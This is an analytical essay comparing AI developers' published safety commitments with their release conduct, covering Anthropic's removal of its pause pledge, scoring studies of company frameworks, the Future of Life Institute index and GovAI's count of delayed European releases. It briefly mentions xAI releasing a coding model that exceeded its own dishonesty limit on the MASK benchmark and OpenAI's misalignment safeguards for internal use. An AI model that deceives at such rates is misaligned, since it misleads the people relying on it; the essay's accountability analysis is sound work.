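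If the warnings were marketing, they were risky marketing. In mid-2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable. The order suspended Fable 5, and some technologists blamed it on Anthropic's repeated warnings. It also complicates any record of the company's conduct. From a list of only the dates when Fable was available, Anthropic would appear to have withdrawn the model out of caution, when the government had made the decision.

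### Money and the Pentagon

The removal of the pause commitment also has possible commercial and political causes. Anthropic was worth $965 billion by June and was preparing to sell shares, and a promise to stop training new models would worry many investors. Karnofsky wants policies to achieve the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because he thinks rules that burden companies heavily and achieve little will provoke a backlash against safety work in general. By his own account, then, the burden on business entered into the decision, but as a constraint on what a safety policy can achieve. Interviews with the company's other leaders, or records of their discussions, could show whether they treated it the same way.

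Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* links the change to a pressure campaign by the Pentagon, which wanted to keep using Claude. The timing fits, but Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year earlier. The Pentagon may have affected when Anthropic acted, or how other executives saw the proposal. Showing that its pressure caused the change would require evidence that officials objected to the pause commitment or that the commitment came up in the negotiations.

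Engadget also quotes Chris Painter, the director of METR, who liked the emphasis on open reporting of risks but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment seems bad enough to justify stopping. The old thresholds were supposed to mark such a moment, but by 2026 Anthropic was finding that they did this poorly. That finding supports Painter's worry as much as it supports the company's decision.

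### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, launched an open letter against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public after it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

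The signatories are an unusual mix. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Judea Pearl. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has campaigned to stop superintelligence from being developed, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, whose e/acc movement wants AI to advance faster. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also singled out Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Some signatories run AI companies. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the coalition "rare".

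Such a broad coalition is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one camp. It is weaker evidence of what the company did wrong, because Soares and Verdon almost certainly mean different things by "safe". As with a safety framework written by many people, the surface meaning of the sentence they both signed may not match any one signatory's reasons.

The record also supports some of the charges better than others. Anthropic clearly weakened its pledge to pause, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which the company announced, explained and discussed with TIME. Anthropic is also accused of racing to build what it warns against, but this does not strictly diverge from its statements, because it said in February that it would not promise to stop while others continued. One can think this position reckless, but the company has not concealed it. On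 regulation, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, examined a leaked draft bill from the company and found it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Anthropic had already responded publicly on the pledges when the letter appeared. It had argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, that it had replaced promises it might be unable to keep with ones it could keep, and that it remained free to pause. These arguments address the charge of bad faith better than they address the conclusion that the company is not safe. Anthropic defended its conduct relative to its competitors', while the signatories applied an absolute standard, as the 2023 policy had done. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short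 of what the situation requires.

Ten days after the letter, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion that was losing allies who had helped build it. If the letter was meant to deter investors, it did not obviously succeed.

### Checking conduct against the right version

The pause commitment is the largest part of its policy that Anthropic has removed, but it was not the first. Several earlier changes each relaxed a requirement at about the time it was becoming difficult to meet.

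| Date | What Anthropic changed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of three | It disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 | It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | It activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month |
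| February 2026 | Removed the commitment to pause alone | It was finding a research threshold hard to rule out |
| July 2026 | Narrowed the definition of a model that dramatically speeds up AI research | It wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize" |

Most of these changes have reasonable explanations. Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to rush, for example, and a three-day delay did no obvious harm. Some revisions also tightened the policy. In April 2026 the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But the table shows that an observer who has only the latest text would get a misleadingly clean result, because each requirement disappears from the standard at about the time when checking it would have been most informative.

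The July change affects what remains of the pause commitment. Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, which it defines by their effect on AI research. In the February version, a model counted if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall rate of progress, and in April Anthropic chose the second meaning. In July it decided that a model would not count if AI tools made research far faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall rate the same. Such a model might trigger the promises on one reading of the February text but would not on the July text.

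A reader could easily miss that Anthropic withdrew its promise about ASL-4. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged the company against that commitment, which Anthropic had already withdrawn. The changelog at the end of the July 2026 policy records the withdrawal and gives the reason that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. Anthropic's web page about the policy, as updated in May 2026, describes the same revision as "minor updates" and omits the withdrawal. The charge of quiet weakening fits this withdrawal much better than it fits the February change.

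An observer should therefore judge each release by the version of the policy in force that day, and record every withdrawn promise as a separate event, with its date and the stated reason. Anthropic makes this easier by keeping old versions online and providing marked-up comparisons for several of them. But its May 2026 web page lists no comparison for version 2.1, which dropped the promise about ASL-4, or for version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy might have been unreadable, but readers have to compare the old and new texts themselves to find what was removed.

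## Scoring many companies against their commitments

Most of the developer cases became known because critics thought something had gone wrong. These cases can show that a company broke a promise, but not how often companies do. To estimate that, somebody has to apply the same test to every company, including the ones nobody has complained about. Several groups have scored AI companies in bulk since 2025. Each of the resulting percentages and grades measures something other than how far companies keep their word, though people often quote them as if they measured that.

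### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on phrases from the commitments. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), with an average of 17 per cent according to the study's abstract.

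Wang and colleagues scored the companies only on what they had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis, partly because this let each company control its own score by deciding what to disclose. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to disclose anything, so a company could fulfil the other seven privately and get no credit for them.

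The marks for insider threats depend on what companies have disclosed. The companies had promised a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. Anthropic got a 1 because it had indicated in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it had such a programme. Adobe got a 0, with the explanation "No relevant evidence found". Nobody had inspected a programme at either company, so Anthropic's mark relies on one of its own documents as confirmation that it kept a promise made in another. Adobe may have no programme, or it may have one that it has never described, perhaps because a description could help employees evade it.

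The 17 per cent for weight security therefore does not mean that 17 per cent of the promised protections exist. Even as a measure of disclosure, it is uncertain, because the same paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which the text lists among the companies scoring zero but the tables show with full marks.

Some of the other marks are generous. Anthropic received all four marks for watermarking because it makes no audio or image models to watermark. Without those four indicators, its overall score would fall from 80 to 77 per cent. Meta received the mark for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct contradicted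 those steps.

The two scorers did not accept every claim, however. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but got no mark because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. The scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the marks, compared with about half if they had guessed. They attributed many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments.

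Wang and colleagues scored model-specific indicators using only each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. Google earned six of the seven marks for public reporting, but three months after that cutoff it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone without a model card. One well-documented model was poor evidence of a company's habits, just as one healthy calf would have been poor evidence of how farmers in Kerala treated their calves.

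### Rating the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks. This was probably close to all of them, since *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted "at least 12" companies with frameworks in November 2025. The scoring used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria include whether a company states how much risk it will accept and whether it has an executive in charge of risk.

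The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. These scores measure only statements. A company could raise its score by editing its framework without changing anything else, and a careful company that wrote little down would score poorly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and suggest that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than the industries that supplied the criteria.

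They then calculated that a company adopting the best practice found in any framework on each criterion would score 54 per cent, which they took as evidence that companies could do much better now. The score shows that at least one company was willing to write down each of those commitments, but not that any company has carried them out or that one company could carry out all of them together. Governance had the most room for improvement, with a median score of 20 per cent compared with 75 for the combined best practices. Companies can copy governance arrangements from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk are still under development.

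Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about actions as serious as pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such vague wording makes it hard to "determine whether commitments have been kept".

Vague wording would also distort any count of broken promises. Outsiders could tell that xAI had exceeded its honesty limit because xAI had stated the limit as a number. If it had promised only "appropriate" honesty, it could have released the same model without visibly breaking its promise. A ranking by broken promises would therefore favour companies that promised nothing definite, unless it also recorded how many of each company's promises were clear enough to break.

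### Tracking revisions

Frameworks change, so a score may apply to a text that the company has already replaced. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected successive versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions at seven of the companies. Of 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230, or 75 per cent, became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as an improvement, those 230 make up slightly less than half of all the changes.

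Zhu also checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed the changes. On a strict standard, the accounts failed to disclose 64 per cent of the changes, either omitting them or mentioning the general subject without explaining what had happened to the commitment. They omitted 30 per cent of the changes entirely. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

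On the strict standard, companies failed to report 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. When Zhu counted only complete omissions, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies seem to mention the subject of a weakened promise about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they are less likely to make the change clear when the promise has been weakened.

Zhu coded the documents with help from Anthropic's Claude models, and no other person coded them independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on how clearly the company had announced the change. Using a company's own models to help judge its documents is awkward, though the results were not favorable to Anthropic. In the revision that removed its pause commitment, 56 of the 60 changes to existing commitments weakened them.

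### The Future of Life Institute's grades

In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute graded what companies do as well as what they write. Seven outside reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six subjects. They worked from company documents, safety benchmarks, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
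|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Answering may have raised their scores, since it gave reviewers more evidence and was one of the indicators. Companies with more to report may also have been more willing to answer.

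An outsider cannot tell whether other reviewers would have given similar grades. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, not all of them graded every subject, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published their agreement rate, though it was only 76 per cent. The institute also acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

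One of the index's main findings is that "Safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The institute mainly contrasted leaders' public remarks with their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying, rather than safety promises with releases. Reviewers noted that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and reversed its position on a bill in Illinois within a month. They found Google "largely uncooperative on policy", in contrast to the public messages of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. xAI was mostly silent on policy, although Elon Musk had personally supported an earlier California bill.

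These mismatches are worth knowing about, but a company can lobby against a safety law and still follow its own framework. The institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded the company's own honesty limit, supports that conclusion better than any company's lobbying does.

### Weaker pause pledges at four companies

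The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models came close to specified dangers. This finding is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new documents. The table combines the institute's evidence with Zhu's.

| Company | What changed | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It removed its commitment to pause alone in February 2026 | It still promises to delay in two situations |
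| OpenAI | Since April 2025 it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | It must announce the change, avoid raising the overall risk of severe harm and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Since September 2025 its release decisions may take account of how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models | It still reviews models that reach a critical level before deployment |
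| Meta | In April 2026 its rule for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | The mitigations must reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

The four changes vary in seriousness. OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical was still in place after the reviewers' cut-off date. Meta's change is smaller than the new label suggests, because its old rule also required the company to reduce the risk to moderate. Zhu found that Anthropic had already weakened its commitment in October 2024, when it replaced its general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic's account of that revision did not mention the change. A narrower promise to pause training remained until 2026.

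Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now let competitors' conduct affect their own obligations. The reviewers thought this encouraged a race to the bottom. If each company may relax its safeguards because another has done so, their frameworks set no minimum that applies to all of them. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely in its case. By mid-2026 leaders at all three companies had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but the institute noted that none had committed to move first.

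### Mistral's reply

Mistral, the French company that came last, argued in a statement to Axios that the index's method penalised open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral publishes its models' weights, so businesses can adapt them and add whatever controls they need. It also saw a danger in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

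Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from training a model's safeguards away, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But that indicator belongs to the Current Harms subject, and Mistral would have failed even without that subject. It got an F in four of the other five subjects and a D- in the fifth. A company that releases open weights can still have a whistleblowing policy and publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised at Seoul. Meta's framework covers open-weight releases.

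The reply is stronger as a complaint about whose concerns the index measures. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall grade, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The institute lists concentration of power, which is Mistral's worry, among the harms its benchmarks do not capture. Reviewers who cared most about that danger might have made it a separate subject and ranked Mistral much higher.

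The index therefore partly uses the categories of one community, as Pike said all observers do. The institute recognises a similar difficulty with Chinese companies, which face binding rules and official standards, whereas voluntary promises are more common in the United States. It gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules, and the panel included Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, but companies that publish their own framework still have an advantage.

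Some of the findings do not depend on the reviewers' outlook. For example, Mistral had not published a framework, and Meta had changed the wording of its rule. The overall letter grade depends much more on what the reviewers consider important, so the individual entries are better evidence.

The index and Stelling and colleagues' ratings both rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is also weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced the ratings, for the index's section on frameworks.

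### What a count like Harris's would need

Harris could compare the farmers' rule with a count of living calves. The nearest equivalent for AI companies is in GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. GovAI recorded which models reached Europe later than the United States or not at all. Companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the European Union and 7 per cent in the United Kingdom.

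GovAI counted conduct, and outsiders can check much of the count without asking the companies. The count also has some of the kind of variation that Harris got from Uttar Pradesh, because the same company offers the same model in places with different laws. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection. But it did not study safety promises or match releases to them.

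A researcher could start by joining GovAI's list of releases to Zhu's collection of frameworks, so that each release is matched with the promises in force on the day it came out. Two people should then code the releases separately. The list also has to include routine releases that attracted no complaints, since leaving them out would make broken promises look more common than they are.

The researcher would also need a separate category for releases where the evidence is missing. Wang and colleagues give a zero both for missing evidence and for other failures. Suppose a company promised to publish a card on the day of each release, and the promise covered 40 releases. Thirty cards appeared on time, four were late, and for six releases nobody had saved a dated copy of the page where the card should have appeared. The company broke its promise in 4 of the 34 cases with evidence, or 12 per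 cent. Counting the other six as failures would raise the figure to 25 per cent.

Even an accurate rate would have to be compared with something, as Harris compared male calves with females. For companies, one could compare releases where the promise was easy to keep, such as minor updates, with major launches within days of a rival's. If cards were late equally often in both groups, pressure from rivals would be a poor explanation for the delays.

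Models that companies never release are harder to include. A missing model may be evidence that a company kept its promise, whereas the missing calves in Kerala were evidence that farmers had broken their rule. OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but if another company cancelled a model for the same reason without announcing it, that company would get no credit in a list of releases.

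## Explaining the gaps and weighing the two kinds of evidence

Even an accurate count of broken promises would not explain why companies break them. Harris wanted to know why people's accounts sometimes match their conduct and sometimes don't, and the five developer cases include examples of both.

| Case | Rule | Conduct | Company's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Deploy only if the dishonesty rate on MASK is below 50% | Released a coding model that scored 71.9% | Few people would use a coding model as a general assistant | Broken, and later removed |
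| Google, February 2026 | Reassess a model after a material gain in performance | Released a much stronger Deep Think without a new published evaluation | It ran on a model Google had already evaluated; later, Google had also run further tests | Reinterpreted, and perhaps kept |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Used GPT-5.3-Codex internally without showing that it met the standard | The rule covered only models with long-range autonomy | Reinterpreted; broken on the better reading, if internal use was large-scale |
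| OpenAI, August 2026 | Halt development at Critical until a safeguards standard exists | Paused part of the work on Astra, then released it with restrictions | The work that continued met the new security requirements | Halt kept only in part; safeguards before release kept, by OpenAI's own judgement |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Removed the promise before, by its own account, it had to pause | Pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace | Changed |

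The outcomes depend partly on how each company drafted its rule. xAI had stated a number, which left it little room for reinterpretation. Google had written "material", and OpenAI had put its requirement in one line of a table, so both could argue about what their rules meant. The outcomes therefore don't show that xAI is the only company willing to exceed a limit. An explanation of the gaps also has to account for OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, where the company did what it had said it would do.

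### Competition, capital and computing power

Harris built on Marx and Engels, who proposed to start from people's material lives instead of from what they "say, imagine, conceive". An AI developer's material needs are chips, data centres, electricity and a great deal of money, much of it from investors who expect a return. A materialist would expect these needs to shape what a company releases, and its safety documents to change to match those releases.

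This explanation does not require anyone at the company to be greedy or dishonest. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns, so even a company founded out of concern for safety would have to act like a profit-maximiser to keep their support. Anthropic removed its pause commitment 19 months after the prediction.

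If the materialists are right, we should expect companies to keep easy promises, such as publishing a system card, and to loosen burdensome ones, such as pausing, at about the time they would have to act on them. Anthropic's revisions fit this well, since it relaxed several requirements just as they were becoming hard to meet. We should also expect companies to make their duties depend on what competitors do, as OpenAI did in its clause about rivals' releases, which Fortune (2025) reported had drawn criticism.

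xAI's decision to drop its honesty limit fits less well. The limit had been inconvenient in August 2025, but by the time xAI dropped it, its published scores were well below the limit, which probably constrained the company very little. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos went beyond the thresholds in its policy, and OpenAI gave up sales when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

A materialist can explain these cases too, by pointing to lawsuits, nervous customers or an approaching share sale. Each explanation may be correct, but someone who attributes both a release and a cancellation to profit has not shown that profit explains either. To test the idea, a researcher would have to estimate the costs of both choices before knowing which the company made.

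Calling the explanation "materialist" also gives Harris a little too much credit. Chips and electricity belong to what he called infrastructure, but shareholder pressure is closer to what he called structure. Evidence that investors influence safety policies would therefore not confirm his claim that infrastructure comes first.

### Releases delayed in Europe

Testing whether outside conditions change conduct requires comparing the same companies under different conditions. GovAI's count of model releases allows this comparison for Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic across the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Their models were released late or not at all more often in the EU than in the UK.

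The difference between the EU and Britain is especially useful because their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models.

Anthropic launched the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU 71 days after its US launch, but developers in both places got access through the API at the same time. The model was the same, so its abilities cannot explain the delay. The cause was probably something about offering it to consumers in Europe.

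Companies also responded differently to the same regulators. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain, the highest rates among the four companies. Outside conditions influenced the companies' conduct but did not fully determine it.

These figures support a looser claim than Harris's. Harris classes law and its enforcement as structure, and GovAI attributed only nine of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to non-regulatory causes, such as shortages of computing power, missing language support or unfinished products. GovAI also had to judge causes from public sources, and a company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to blame regulators when its product isn't ready.

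The data concern privacy law more than safety promises, but they suggest that firm enforcement can affect releases. California's SB 53 may have less influence. Gallagher compares its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. A fine that small would matter mainly through the publicity and any lawsuits that followed.

### Policies that earn legitimacy

A company may also gain from having a safety policy whether or not anyone follows it. Since the 1970s, sociologists have called the gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work "decoupling". A school, for example, may keep careful records of its teachers' qualifications while nobody inspects their lessons. Parents and officials still support it because it has the features they expect of a school.

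AI developers had similar reasons to write safety frameworks. Sixteen had promised to do so at the Seoul summit, and a large company without a framework began to look negligent. If a framework existed mainly for appearances, one would expect staff to ignore it when releasing a model, nobody to be clearly responsible for applying it, and managers to keep inspectors away.

xAI fits much of this description. It did not mention its limit in the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found nothing at the company that tied a breached threshold to a release decision.

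The GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows a milder version. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". It explained only in a later note why it thought the misalignment safeguards did not apply. Someone who read only the introduction would have thought that OpenAI had applied every safeguard in the table.

Decoupling explains Anthropic's case poorly. A company that kept a pause commitment only for show would have had little reason to remove it, since it could always have found that no model crossed the threshold. Removing it brought months of criticism, which Anthropic most likely accepted because people at the company expected the promise to bind them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR assess the risks from their internal agents and had no editorial control over the assessment, an arrangement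 that an organisation with something to hide would usually avoid.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on decoupling, argues that the gap between policy and practice has distracted attention from a more common gap between means and ends, which it calls "means–ends decoupling". An organisation with this second gap follows its policy, but doing so does little to achieve the policy's purpose. According to the review, such organisations are likely to become more complicated internally, to reform themselves constantly and often to divert resources from their main goals.

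xAI's limit could have produced this kind of gap. Had the company kept every model below 50 per cent, it would have complied fully and perhaps been no safer, because MASK reveals little about the risk of losing control of an AI system. The frequent rewriting of safety frameworks also resembles constant reform, although a fast-changing technology would require some rewriting anyway. Comparing statements with conduct cannot reveal a gap between means and ends, because the statements and the conduct match.

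### Promises that people meant

A company's staff may sincerely intend to keep a promise and then find it harder to keep than they expected. If so, we would expect them to do some of the demanding work before giving way, disagree among themselves, and explain what they are giving up. Anthropic's case fits this best. Karnofsky reports both the work and the disagreement, and Anthropic announced the removal and gave its reasons.

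The partial pause on Astra is some evidence that OpenAI's promise mattered, because OpenAI says the pause was expensive. A company indifferent to its promise could have quietly continued all the work. But such a company might also have paused because it feared another attack like the one on Hugging Face, so the evidence is not clear.

A company can be sincere and under material pressure at the same time. Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" is what one would expect either from someone who wanted to keep the promise but thought the market had made it unwise, or from someone who had never cared much about it. The two would behave differently if the pressure eased. If governments offered the kind of enforceable agreement to slow down that Anthropic has suggested, a sincere company should accept it even if that meant losing its lead, while a company concerned mainly with its position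 would hold out for terms that protected it.

### Disagreements about wording

Some gaps may come from wording that careful people read differently. If so, we would expect readers with no stake to disagree too, and the company's reading to appear in records from before the dispute. We would also expect the company to sometimes choose a reading that puts it at a disadvantage.

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex only partly meets these expectations. The wording OpenAI relied on was older than the dispute, but the company didn't explain it publicly until the dispute had begun, and the outside experts whom reporters quoted thought the text was clear. OpenAI decided against itself when in doubt about the High rating, but in its own favour when in doubt about autonomy.

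Google's case is harder to judge, because nobody has shown that the spokesperson was using "model" in the glossary's technical sense. Elsewhere in its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind avoided this kind of dispute by labelling its capability levels for misalignment as illustrative and setting no explicit limits on acceptable risk for them. Readers could not mistake those levels for firm promises, but this also left them with no commitment to hold the company to.

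Vague wording explains neither xAI's release nor Anthropic's change. In xAI's case, 71.9 per cent is above 50 on any reading. Anthropic complained that its thresholds were ambiguous, but its promise to pause was clear enough that the company thought it had to remove it.

The same explanation may not work for every company. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that firms facing identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or unplanned. AI developers face similar markets, but a researcher would need interviews on a similar scale to learn whether their gaps have similar causes.

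### What each kind of evidence is good for

Readers often want a comparison like this to help them predict what a company will release, hold it to its word, or judge whether its people were sincere, and each purpose requires different evidence.

The best evidence for predicting how a company will handle a release is what it did in similar releases and what it now stands to gain or lose. To judge whether Google will publish a model card with its next major model, for example, a reader should look first at its recent launches and only then at its framework.

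Past conduct can mislead when conditions have changed. GovAI found that European delays became rarer over time, and that companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in the EU or Britain during the first five months of 2026. A forecaster who relied on the average for all eight years would have expected too many delays. An AI developer's record may also be out of date if it comes from before SB 53, or from before the developer had shareholders to satisfy.

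Holding a company to its word means comparing what it did with the text in force at the time. Keeping 30 earlier promises does not excuse breaking the next one, and neither do incentives, though they may explain the breach. This standard is not especially harsh, because the companies write their own rules. The founder of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor, since a company adopts a voluntary plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it.

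Judging sincerity requires testimony or internal records as well as the text and the release. In its 2025 framework, xAI promised to review its compliance regularly and to let employees report breaches anonymously. If an employee reported the score of 71.9 per cent, management's reply would show whether xAI knowingly overrode the limit. If nobody reported it, interviews might reveal whether staff had forgotten the limit, thought it did not apply, or did not trust the reporting system.

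### A worked example

Economists have studied how far to trust statements from people who benefit from being believed. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic model of "cheap talk", in which an informed sender advises someone who knows less. The more their interests diverge, the less information the sender's messages convey, until they convey none. A costly action can be more informative. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains that such a signal is credible when its costs ensure that deceptive senders "cannot send the signal with impunity".

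A likelihood ratio can quantify the difference. It compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two hypotheses. Suppose a firm is either reliable, meaning it usually keeps expensive safety promises, or unreliable, and that an observer thinks the two are equally likely before seeing any evidence. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Probability if reliable | Probability if unreliable | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the firm is reliable, starting from 50% |
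|---|---|---|---|---|
| It promises to withhold unsafe models | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| It cancels a nearly finished model that failed its safety tests | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
| It cancels such a model when customers would probably have rejected it anyway | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| It releases the failed model unchanged | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 12.5% |

The second row starts with even odds, 1 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of reliability, or a probability of 80 per cent. The promise barely changes the odds, because nearly every firm would make it. Ten promises would raise the probability to 63 per cent if each were independent evidence, but repeated promises add little because a firm willing to publish one would probably publish the others too.

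The third row is more relevant to GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers might have disliked the model too. The cancellation is still evidence of reliability, but weaker evidence than if the model had been certain to sell well.

The table also shows the problem with reading every action as a symptom of the same motive. If cancelling a failed model makes a firm look more reliable, then releasing it must make the firm look less reliable. A critic who thinks reliable and unreliable firms are equally likely to cancel has assigned a likelihood ratio of 1, and should not change their mind when a firm cancels. Defenders who would excuse any release have the same problem.

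The cost has to deter unreliable firms more than reliable ones, and even a large cost may not do this. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models during development and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout it. OpenAI had just spent heavily on both. Darren Kimura, whose company specialises in AI control systems, said that such rules could create a "moat" by burdening smaller competitors, but that the protections might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had itself warned California that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs that large firms can. A company that wanted safer AI might therefore make the same request as one that wanted fewer competitors, so the request is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive.

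A promise is also more credible if it is hard to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about advanced AI, distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the forbidden action difficult or impossible. Anthropic's original promise to pause was not a foreclosure guarantee, because the company could rewrite it.

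### What the record leaves out

Broken promises attract more attention than kept ones. Suppose a company makes 100 releases and breaks a promise in ten of them. If the press covers eight of the ten breaches but only nine of the 90 releases where the company kept its word, readers will hear about 17 releases, and nearly half of those will be breaches, although the true rate is 10 per cent.

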